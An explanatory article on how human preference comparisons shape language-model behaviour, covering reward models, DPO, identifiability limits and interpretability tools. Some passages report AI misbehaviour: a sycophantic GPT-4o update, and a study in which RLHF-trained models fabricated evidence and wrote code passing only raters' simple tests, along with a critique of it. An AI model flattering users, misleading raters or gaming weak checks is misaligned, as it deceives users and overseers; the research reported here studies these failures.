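# Interpretability of preference learning: how far human preferences can be traced to model behaviour

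## How human comparisons are turned into a model's behaviour

Interpretability of preference learning is the study of what language models learn from human judgements about which of two answers is better, and how those judgements shape the finished model's behaviour. A language model begins as a base model, a network that has learned to continue text. If a user asks a base model for the capital of France, it may add the same question about Germany and Italy. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show why developers train the model further. They first train it to imitate good answers. Then they use preference training, in which people's choices between answers steer the model towards a tone, a length and a degree of caution that would be hard to write down as rules.

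Training a model on human comparisons can produce behaviour that surprises its developers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) discusses a GPT-4o update that flattered users, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) discusses a series of models that kept mentioning goblins. Explaining such results requires tracing the steps from a person's choice to a model's answer, and the simplest way to learn those steps is to follow one choice through them.

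Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, which serves as the prompt, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is cycling to the beach with a woman the next day for his first ever date and does not know what to bring. A language model picks each next word at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so developers can sample several different answers to one prompt, from one model or from several. One summary of the beach post, the plain summary, covers the date, the beach and the two questions about what to bring and do. Another, the fuller summary, adds that this is a first date, that the pair will cycle, and that the writer is "a bit nervous and excited".

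A rater, a person who compares answers, reads both summaries, with instructions to judge how faithfully each one conveys the post to someone who has not read it. Suppose the rater picks the fuller one. The result is a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the two answers, and a label for the chosen answer. It does not record the rater's reason, which may have been the bicycle, the nerves, or just the extra length.

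Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds and produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. To get more comparisons from each reading, they had about 40 raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs.

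### From choices to a score

Training a model takes far more judgements than raters can supply. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the summarising model wrote a summary and received a score a million times. Developers therefore fit a reward model, which gives a single score to any answer to any prompt, in place of the raters.

A reward model is a language model with a different final step. A language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, which it then uses to predict the next word. Developers replace that prediction step with a weighted sum of the numbers, which gives a single score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The weights of the sum start out random, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned from text, so the reward model starts preference training with a great deal of knowledge about language.

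To connect scores with choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that the chance of choosing answer A over answer B is A's share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of the scores, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the scores enters. Training then adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all pairs:

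loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

Before training, the two beach summaries might score about the same, and the loss on the pair would be 0.69. Training raises the fuller summary's score relative to the plain one's. The strength of this adjustment equals the probability that the reward model still gives to the rejected summary, so it is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.12 when the preferred summary leads by two. A pair therefore has a stronger effect when the reward model's ordering contradicts the rater's label, even if the rater made a mistake.

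Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change any predicted choice. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged zero. A more serious problem is that the Bradley–Terry model assumes people judge all answers to a prompt on one shared scale. It has no term for who is judging, although raters often disagree.

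### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model that writes the answers. It starts as a copy of the model that has learned to imitate good answers, here called the starting model. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy receives a prompt and samples an answer, and the reward model scores the answer as a whole. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Raters take no part in this stage, and the 31,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's policy had no human labels.

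Left to itself, this procedure would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including odd texts unlike any that raters ever compared. Developers counter this with a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model, training seeks the policy that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the policy and the starting model behave identically, and β is the weight of the penalty. If the policy writes an answer twice as often as the starting model did, the penalty for that answer is 0.69β, and the answer needs that much extra reward to offset it.

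Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. In the summarising work, OpenAI varied the penalty's weight, β, with lower values allowing stronger optimisation. As optimisation got stronger, raters liked the summaries more up to a point, then less.

The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work. Call it q:

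q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. For any single prompt, the objective equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π, q). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π = q. The objective therefore reaches its maximum at π = q.

The ideal policy weights each answer by its old probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. If the starting model writes the two beach summaries equally often and the fuller one scores 1 higher, then with β = 1 the ideal policy writes the fuller summary 2.7 times as often as the plain one, or 73% of the time, which matches the share of raters who would prefer it. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so the plain summary practically disappears. The preference of a modest majority of raters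 can therefore become what the model does almost every time, depending on β, which the raters never see.

The starting model matters just as much. An answer it writes a thousand times less often than a rival needs a reward advantage of 6.9β to become equally likely, and an answer it gives zero probability never appears. Behaviour after preference training is therefore a product of two factors, one from the starting model and one from the raters. Real training runs reach q only approximately, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer and the algorithm has to work from samples. The formula indicates the direction of the change but predicts its exact size poorly.

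Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same relation backwards. Solved for the reward, the formula gives r(x, y) = β · log(q(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x), and the awkward last term cancels in the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues put that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the policy on preference pairs directly:

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))).

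DPO does not train a separate reward model that researchers could inspect. But researchers who have both the policy (π) and the starting model (π₀) can compute β · log(π / π₀) for an answer and interpret it as the policy's implied score.

### What developers reward now

The score in the objective can also come from sources other than human comparisons, and developers have added such sources since InstructGPT. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said its reward signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models), and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

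Human comparisons are still used. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Anthropic uses crowd workers for "preference selection". Post-training as a whole, however, is meant to align the model with the values in a written constitution.

For mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer against a known solution or run the code, so the reward needs no human or learned judge. For open-ended tasks, many developers now write rubrics. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it, a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, an AI grader assesses each one, and a formula combines the grades into one number. The result depends strongly on the grader. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares the older options. Reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while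 checkable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can verify.

The order of the stages has changed too. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert traces the recipes from InstructGPT's three steps to Tülu 3, an open model from 2024 that was trained on about a million preference pairs and then with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 prompts whose answers could be checked. In 2026, several developers trained specialist models separately with reinforcement learning, then trained one final model to reproduce their behaviour. Kimi K3 learned from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten.

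A learned preference is harder to trace when a model is trained on several kinds of feedback. If a current model writes long answers, the cause may be raters who liked length, an AI grader with the same bias, a rubric item that rewards completeness, or a teacher model that had already learned to write long answers. Comparisons are the least transparent of these sources, because a rubric's criteria are written down and a code test has a definite condition for passing.

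### Four things that an explanation can be

Explaining a learned preference can mean predicting choices, describing them in words, finding their cause inside the model, or identifying the training data responsible. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

A reward model can predict raters' choices well, but it does not explain them. Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models matched 69.6% of the choices of raters in the held-out group, against 72.4% for raters in the training groups. Both figures are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with one another, about 73%.

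People can check a description of what raters prefer. OpenAI reported that its raters tended to prefer longer summaries and that the trained models converged on the maximum length allowed. With length held equal, the rate at which raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. The description "raters like length" was therefore correct, but it explained a minority of the improvement.

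An internal cause is a part of the model's activity that produces the preference. Correlation alone cannot identify one, because some activity inside a reward model may rise and fall with the length of a summary without affecting the score. Researchers have to change the activity and observe the result. Tracing the preference to training data is a separate task, which involves finding the preference pairs, or the reward signal among several, that produced it. The most direct test is to retrain the model without those pairs or that signal and see whether the preference disappears. Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers often have to estimate the answer instead.

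Researchers studying the internal causes of a model's behaviour rely heavily on two techniques, sparse autoencoders and activation patching. Both belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a network performs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the two techniques together as part of the theory of deep learning.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features. At each word, this activity is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. A single number seldom has a meaning of its own, because each feature is spread over many numbers and features overlap. The SAE's first half turns the activity h into a much longer list of features f, and its second half uses them to rebuild the activity as ĥ. A common form of training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|, where the first term penalises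 rebuilding errors, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "mentions being nervous". The label is a hypothesis. Any activity the SAE fails to rebuild stays unexplained. Researchers can also train an SAE on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. The features then describe the answers in a dataset.

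Activation patching measures the causal effect of activity at a chosen point in a network. Suppose a reward model scores the fuller beach summary 2.0 with the remark about nerves and 1.0 without it. A researcher records the activity at one point during the run with the remark, then repeats the run without it and overwrites the activity at that point with the recorded values. If the score rises from 1.0 to 1.8, the activity at that point is enough to restore four fifths of the difference. This result covers one pair of texts, and researchers need to test many pairs before they can generalise. Patching can also put the network into a state that no real text would produce, which may make the measured effect misleading. Researchers need other methods to find out what the activity represents and which preference pairs led the model to develop it.

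## What a set of comparisons leaves undetermined

Even a tool that showed exactly how a reward model computes each score could not show what the raters wanted where their comparisons fit several preferences equally well. In those cases, the score depends on what the base model had already learned, on the details of training, or on chance. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and much of a reward is not identifiable from comparisons.

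### Scores that fit the same labels

The predicted choices depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change those choices. The amount can differ between prompts. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) write it as C(x), a free constant for each prompt x.

Adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt does not affect the ideal policy, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, which the normalising term Z(x) cancels. The constant does matter when people compare scores across prompts. If a medical answer scores 3 and a poem scores 1, raters would not necessarily like the medical answer better. It also matters when researchers take the median or minimum score from several reward models, since each model may have its own constants. Eisenstein and colleagues removed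 this ambiguity by adding a small penalty on (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))², which pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, developed a general theory of what data leaves undetermined about a reward. They treat a data source as a function f that maps the true reward R to data. If f(R) = f(R′), no amount of data from that source can distinguish R from R′. They treat the intended use of the reward as another function g, such as one that maps a reward to its best policies. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if f(R) = f(R′) always implies g(R) = g(R′).

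The theorems cover an agent that moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step, while raters compare the resulting sequences. If raters compare complete sequences and choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, even unlimited comparisons leave the reward undetermined in two ways. First, the reward for steps the agent can never reach is arbitrary. Second, reward can shift between steps without affecting the comparisons, as long as every sequence's total changes by the same amount. For example, a later penalty can cancel an early bonus. This shift adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ discounts later rewards and Φ is any function with one value across all starting states. Labels on whole summaries likewise cannot determine which sentence earned the credit. If raters also compare fragments of any length, the ambiguity about how reward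 is divided between steps disappears.

Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more than error-free raters, who would reveal little beyond the order of the options. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters make fewer mistakes as the gap between two options' scores widens, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited labels for each pair. With one label per pair, the error rate has to be estimated from similar pairs, and pooled labels cannot be used to separate one rater's noise from disagreement between raters, a problem that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats as one of social choice. The assumed model of choice also matters. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), a reward is easier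 to identify if raters judge behaviour by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best option, than if they judge it by the reward it collects.

### When correct answers are also longer

The label also omits the reason for a choice. Good answers tend to have several attractive features at once, so the label often doesn't show which of them led to the choice.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer is longer in 900 pairs and shorter in the other 100. Raters pick the correct answer 75% of the time in both groups. The rule "prefer correct" matches 750 of the 1,000 labels. "Prefer longer" matches 675 labels in the large group and 25 in the small one, or 700 in all. A rule that ignores correctness therefore predicts 70% of the labels, compared with 75% for the rule the raters were trying to follow.

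All the evidence against the length rule comes from the 100 pairs in which the longer answer is wrong. A sample of 100 pairs would contain about ten of these, and with exactly ten, the length rule would do at least as well as the correctness rule 8% of the time by chance. The raters' overall success rate does not distinguish between the two rules, because raters who looked only at length, and picked the longer answer 81% of the time, would also pick the correct answer in 75% of pairs.

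Suppose a reward model adds a points for the correct answer in a pair and b points for the longer one. The correct answer then scores a + b higher than the other if it is longer, and a − b higher if it is shorter. In the 900 pairs where the correct answer is longer, σ(a + b) = 0.75, so a + b = 1.1. These pairs determine the sum, but not how much of it comes from correctness and how much from length. If the correct answer were longer in every pair, even unlimited data would not determine the split.

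The split of weight between correctness and length determines which answer is preferred once a policy starts to write long wrong answers. The correctness rule always picks a short correct answer over a long wrong one, and the length rule always does the opposite, even though the two rules agreed on 90% of the training pairs. Optimisation magnifies the difference. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the short correct answer over the long wrong one by about 59,000 if all the weight is on correctness, and divides them by the same number if all the weight is on length.

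### Differences that the pairs never contained

Comparisons can reveal a preference for a feature only if that feature differs between paired answers. If no answer in the dataset contains a joke, for example, the labels carry no information about jokes. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) makes this limit precise without assuming that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from the conditional preference distribution, the probability that a label favours answer y over y′, given that the dataset compares the two for prompt x. This probability is defined only for pairs that the collection process can produce.

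They prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted choices come closest to this distribution in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. If some set of scores can match the distribution exactly, training on unlimited data recovers the right probabilities for almost every compared pair, but this is not guaranteed for other pairs. If no set of scores can match it, training gives an approximation that depends on which pairs the collectors included. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the Bradley–Terry model held and 6.6 when it did not. The model is a safe assumption if the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent draws. Pukdee and colleagues warn that it may fail if a developer writes the chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

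Comparisons can support conclusions about two answers that raters never compared directly, if a chain of other comparisons connects them. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives each pair a score gap of about 1. A then scores about 2 higher than C, and the model predicts that raters would prefer A to C 88% of the time. If no chain connects two groups of answers, the comparisons don't determine how answers in one group rank against answers in the other.

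Shared features also link answers in a reward model, so Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity for a whole class of scoring functions. For any two functions in the class, they compare how much the functions' score gaps differ on the compared pairs with how much the functions differ on the test answers. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the first difference to the second. When connectivity is near zero, two reward models can agree closely on the training data and still disagree on the test answers.

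When scores are weighted sums of features, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In the example of correctness and length, the covariance matrix of the feature differences has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.8, for the sum a + b, and 0.2, for the difference a − b, so the 1,000 pairs contain nine times as much information about the sum as about the difference.

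Pukdee and colleagues also trained four reward models from the same underlying language model, each on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four models on prompts from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, with labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity to the test (× 10⁻⁴) | Average score gap | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
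| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with the lowest connectivity do worse than the others, but they also emphasise safety, while the test covers general instructions. HH-RLHF has almost four times the connectivity of PKU-SafeRLHF but slightly lower accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish how much of the difference in accuracy connectivity explains.

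How developers build pairs can even determine the size of the learned preference. Developers commonly sample N answers, take the best as the chosen answer and pair it with another. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar derive the learned score for the case where the rejected answer is an independent sample. Apart from a constant for each prompt, this score is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's chance of being the best of N to its chance of being sampled. If every answer is rare, the score is about (N − 1) · log F, where F is the share of sampled answers that the answer equals or beats.

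The formula preserves the order of the answers but not the strength of the preference. The best possible answer leads the median one by 0.7 when N = 2 and by 4.9 when N = 8, however strongly raters prefer it. A larger N also leaves fewer comparisons among middling answers.

### Same data, different seeds

If the data leave part of a reward undetermined, reward models that differ only by chance should agree on familiar text and diverge on new text. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested this with T5 language models. They pretrained five copies at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each copy as a reward model five times per task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

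The reward models were nearly interchangeable on held-out pairs from the training distribution. The largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on helpful dialogue, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The researchers then had each model choose the best of 16 sampled answers. Two models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Models from other pretraining runs also gave the chosen answers much lower scores than the model that chose them did. When the researchers trained policies on these rewards, the reward models disagreed even more about how to rank the policies' answers, especially under a weak KL penalty.

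Reward models differed more when their pretraining seeds varied than when only their reward-training seeds did. All the models were trained on the same preference pairs, so the raters cannot have caused these differences. Part of what looks like a learned preference came from how a particular base model happened to represent text. Averaging several reward models reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the models shared some errors. For instance, every model in a group could give a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the question. Agreement between seeds therefore does not prove that the raters' labels determined a preference.

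*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment that supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Ten reward models were trained on the same data. They shared a frozen language model, Gemma-2B-it, and differed only in the final layer that computes the score. The variance of their scores for a given answer ranged from 3 to 14, which is a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 to 3.7 points. Because the variance was measured one answer at a time, some of it may come from the free constant C(x), which has no effect on which answer a model prefers. The constant cannot explain the result from Eisenstein and colleagues, who compared which answers their models picked.

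### What raters choose and what serves them

Even a dataset that fully determined what raters choose would leave open whether those choices were good for them. A rater may want a correct answer but pick a wrong one because it sounds confident. A reward model fitted to such choices learns to reward a confident tone.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested for this effect with language models. One group of crowd workers rated 900 texts for overall quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and another group marked ten types of error in the same texts. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented the request had much less effect.

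The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively. They also annotated 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate which errors the texts really contained. Crowd workers missed more factual errors in assertive texts. When the models wrote cautiously, the crowd workers reported more factual errors than in ordinary texts, although the researchers found fewer. Perceived assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone does not show that tone caused the ratings, since better answers may also sound more assured, but the missed errors are direct evidence that tone misled people.

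A policy trained on such ratings might learn to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested for this in two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 raters had three minutes to judge which answer was right. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program was correct. The reading policies learned from either a general reward model, fitted to users' votes on chatbot answers, or one fitted to judgements of similar arguments. The programming policy was rewarded when its programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, which stood in for the few simple tests that raters tend to write.

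| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The trained reading models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

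Later work cast doubt on the cause. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and reran one setting. They found that the reading policy was given only the start of each story, and that 86–88% of the shortened examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. In the rerun, which used the general reward model, they supplied the full stories, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%.

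The critics did not repeat the human study or retrain models for the other two settings, though they found that the setup also cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original results still show that time-limited raters can accept persuasive wrong answers more often after a model has trained on a flawed reward, but they are weak evidence that ordinary preference training has this effect when the policy and reward model have the information they need. Chandna and colleagues accept that the incentive exists, and note that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in deployed systems.

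### How far better questions narrow the gap

In the example of correctness and length, developers could collect new pairs in which the correct answer is longer only half the time. The smaller eigenvalue would rise from 0.2 to 1, so each pair would carry five times as much information about the split between the two features. This works only for features that somebody has thought to vary. In simulations by Pukdee and colleagues, choosing pairs for better connectivity improved accuracy when the differences in reward were large, but not when they were too small to learn.

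Questions about single answers can fix quantities that comparisons leave free. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average value r and a spread s, which allows for varying judgements. Comparisons cannot identify both, since doubling every r and s leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The proposed remedy is to ask whether each answer exceeds two fixed levels of quality, τ₁ and τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of "yes" answers, then

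s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

If raters place an answer above level 0 in 84% of judgements and above level 1 in 50%, then r and s both equal 1. So two extra questions are enough to determine r and s, as long as values follow a normal curve and raters apply the same levels to every prompt.

Raters can also explain their choices. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred, which value of each feature they preferred, and which features mattered. The method treats any feature a person doesn't mention as irrelevant and creates new pairs by swapping its values. If two mushrooms differ in six features and only colour matters, one answer yields 31 extra pairs. In simulations and a study with 36 people, the method learned more accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than a method that used choices alone.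 The gains were largest when few features mattered. The paper reports the gains as learning curves and doesn't give a single figure for how many labels the method saves.

The extra questions did not significantly increase the time people took or their frustration, although with groups of 12, the study could easily have missed a moderate increase. A larger limitation is that participants followed reward rules the researchers had given them, so they knew the correct reasons in advance and the study could not test whether people can report their own. Swapping features is also much easier for mushrooms than for text, where changing whether an answer is correct usually means rewriting it. And a direct question about a feature can be affected by the same bias as an overall choice, since the crowd workers who missed errors in assertive texts had been asked specifically whether each text was factually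 wrong.

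## Finding out which preferences a dataset records

Before training a model on a set of preference pairs, researchers can measure some property of both answers in each pair and test whether the difference predicts which answer the rater chose. If answers with more headings are usually chosen, a model trained on the pairs may learn to write headings, even if the raters chose those answers for other reasons.

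### Attributes chosen in advance

The oldest approach starts with a list of attributes and fits a logistic regression. With length and tables on the list, the model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(b₁ · (length of A − length of B) + b₂ · (tables in A − tables in B)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a score that people can interpret. Each coefficient gives the effect of one attribute when the other listed attributes are equal.

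Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a more elaborate version to about 128,000 comparisons from Arena (also known as LMArena or Chatbot Arena), a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They measured thirteen features of style and had a language model score each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy mattered most to users. With everything else equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival (on a logarithmic scale) won 60% of the time. Answers with tables won 54% of the time, although an estimated 42% of users prefer answers without them.

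The result of such a regression depends on how researchers measure each attribute. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes, such as being factual, mattered to them and then rated answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey had not mentioned, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text measures meant to capture the seven attributes. People who prioritised an attribute favoured answers from models that other participants perceived as strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on the text measure for it. A weak coefficient for "factual" may therefore mean that the measure missed what people perceive as factual.

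A list of attributes can also omit the ones that matter. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations with an assistant. Chosen answers were on average only about three words longer than rejected ones, and length, refusals and similarity to the prompt each had a weak effect on its own. Testing only those attributes would have revealed little about what the raters wanted.

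### Letting the pairs supply the features

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs no predefined list of features. It distinguishes measurable preferences, which are features that differ between paired answers, from expressed preferences, which are features that predict which answer raters chose. The method looks for measurable preferences without using the labels, and uses the labels only afterwards to identify the expressed ones.

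It first turns each answer into a text embedding of 1,536 numbers. The researchers then compute the difference e(A) − e(B) for answers A and B, and train an SAE to rebuild it from 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. SAEs trained on a language model's internal activity often have tens of thousands of features, but here using more than 32 mostly produced duplicates, because two answers to the same prompt differ in relatively few ways.

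The features can be positive or negative. In the pair of beach summaries, a feature for emotional detail would be positive if the summary that mentions nerves came first, negative if it came second, and zero if neither summary mentioned feelings. When Movva and colleagues tried a standard SAE, which doesn't allow negative values, it learned two features for each such contrast.

A language model then receives five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description of how the two answers differ, such as "uses emojis". Movva and colleagues repeat this with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions. To check each description, another language model reads 300 further pairs and marks which answer fits it better, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's actual values. The researchers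 keep the candidate with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correction for the number of features tested.

Only the last step uses the raters' choices. For each remaining feature z, a logistic regression estimates

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + β · z + γ · (length of A − length of B)).

The length term separates a feature's effect from the effect of answer length. Movva and colleagues report each effect as a change in win rate, which is the predicted chance that A wins when the feature is stronger in A, minus the chance when it is stronger in B. Because they shuffled the order of the answers, an effect of +20 points means the answer with more of the feature wins about 60% of the time.

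### What seven datasets contain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven public datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming questions. The results therefore cover preferences about tone, content and safety, but not how much raters value correct answers. Of the 224 features (32 for each dataset), 160 had descriptions that passed the fidelity check, and 98 of those predicted the raters' choices.

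| Dataset | Features described | Features that predict choices | Example of a large effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 22 | 7 | Refuses the request: −31 points |
| Community Alignment | 31 | 29 | Uses prose instead of lists: −48 |
| HH-RLHF | 24 | 15 | Engages with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
| PRISM | 23 | 13 | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief reply: +44 |
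| Reddit | 25 | 12 | Gives concise, direct advice: +31 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 16 | 7 | Fulfils a harmful request: −34 |
| Tulu 3 mixture | 19 | 15 | Uses coherent, fluent language: +43 |

The way developers produce the answers largely determines what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and they differ in tone and in whether they engage with a topic like abortion. For Community Alignment, a single model wrote four answers to each prompt under instructions to express diverse values. Those answers share a style but differ in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options. Developers can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

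Movva and colleagues compared datasets on the same features by having a language model judge 10,000 pairs of answers from each. In most datasets, people preferred direct answers and structured formatting, but other preferences reversed from one dataset to another. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. LMArena's users liked an informal tone, while the largest effect in PRISM was a dislike of informality. Reddit's users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but raters for Community Alignment disliked such answers.

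The datasets conflicted most sharply over safety. Raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that deflected unethical requests, whereas the strongest preference on LMArena was against refusals. Developers often combine such datasets for training. A reward model fitted to the mixture might learn a weak average of the two preferences, or it might apply each one to prompts like those in the dataset it came from.

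### How much of the choices the features explain

Movva and colleagues tested the features by using them to predict raters' choices. They compared these predictions with those of a reward model, which they made by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on the same data. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the probability that a model gives answer A a higher chance of winning in a random pair where the rater chose A than in a random pair where the rater chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

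| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Trained reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing that the features achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

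A short list of readable features misses about a third of the predictable signal on average, but the share varies widely between datasets. The features do nearly as well as the reward model on LMArena but miss most of what the reward model learned on HH-RLHF. The SAE accounts for only part of the gap on HH-RLHF, since a regression on the full embeddings also captures just half of the available signal there.

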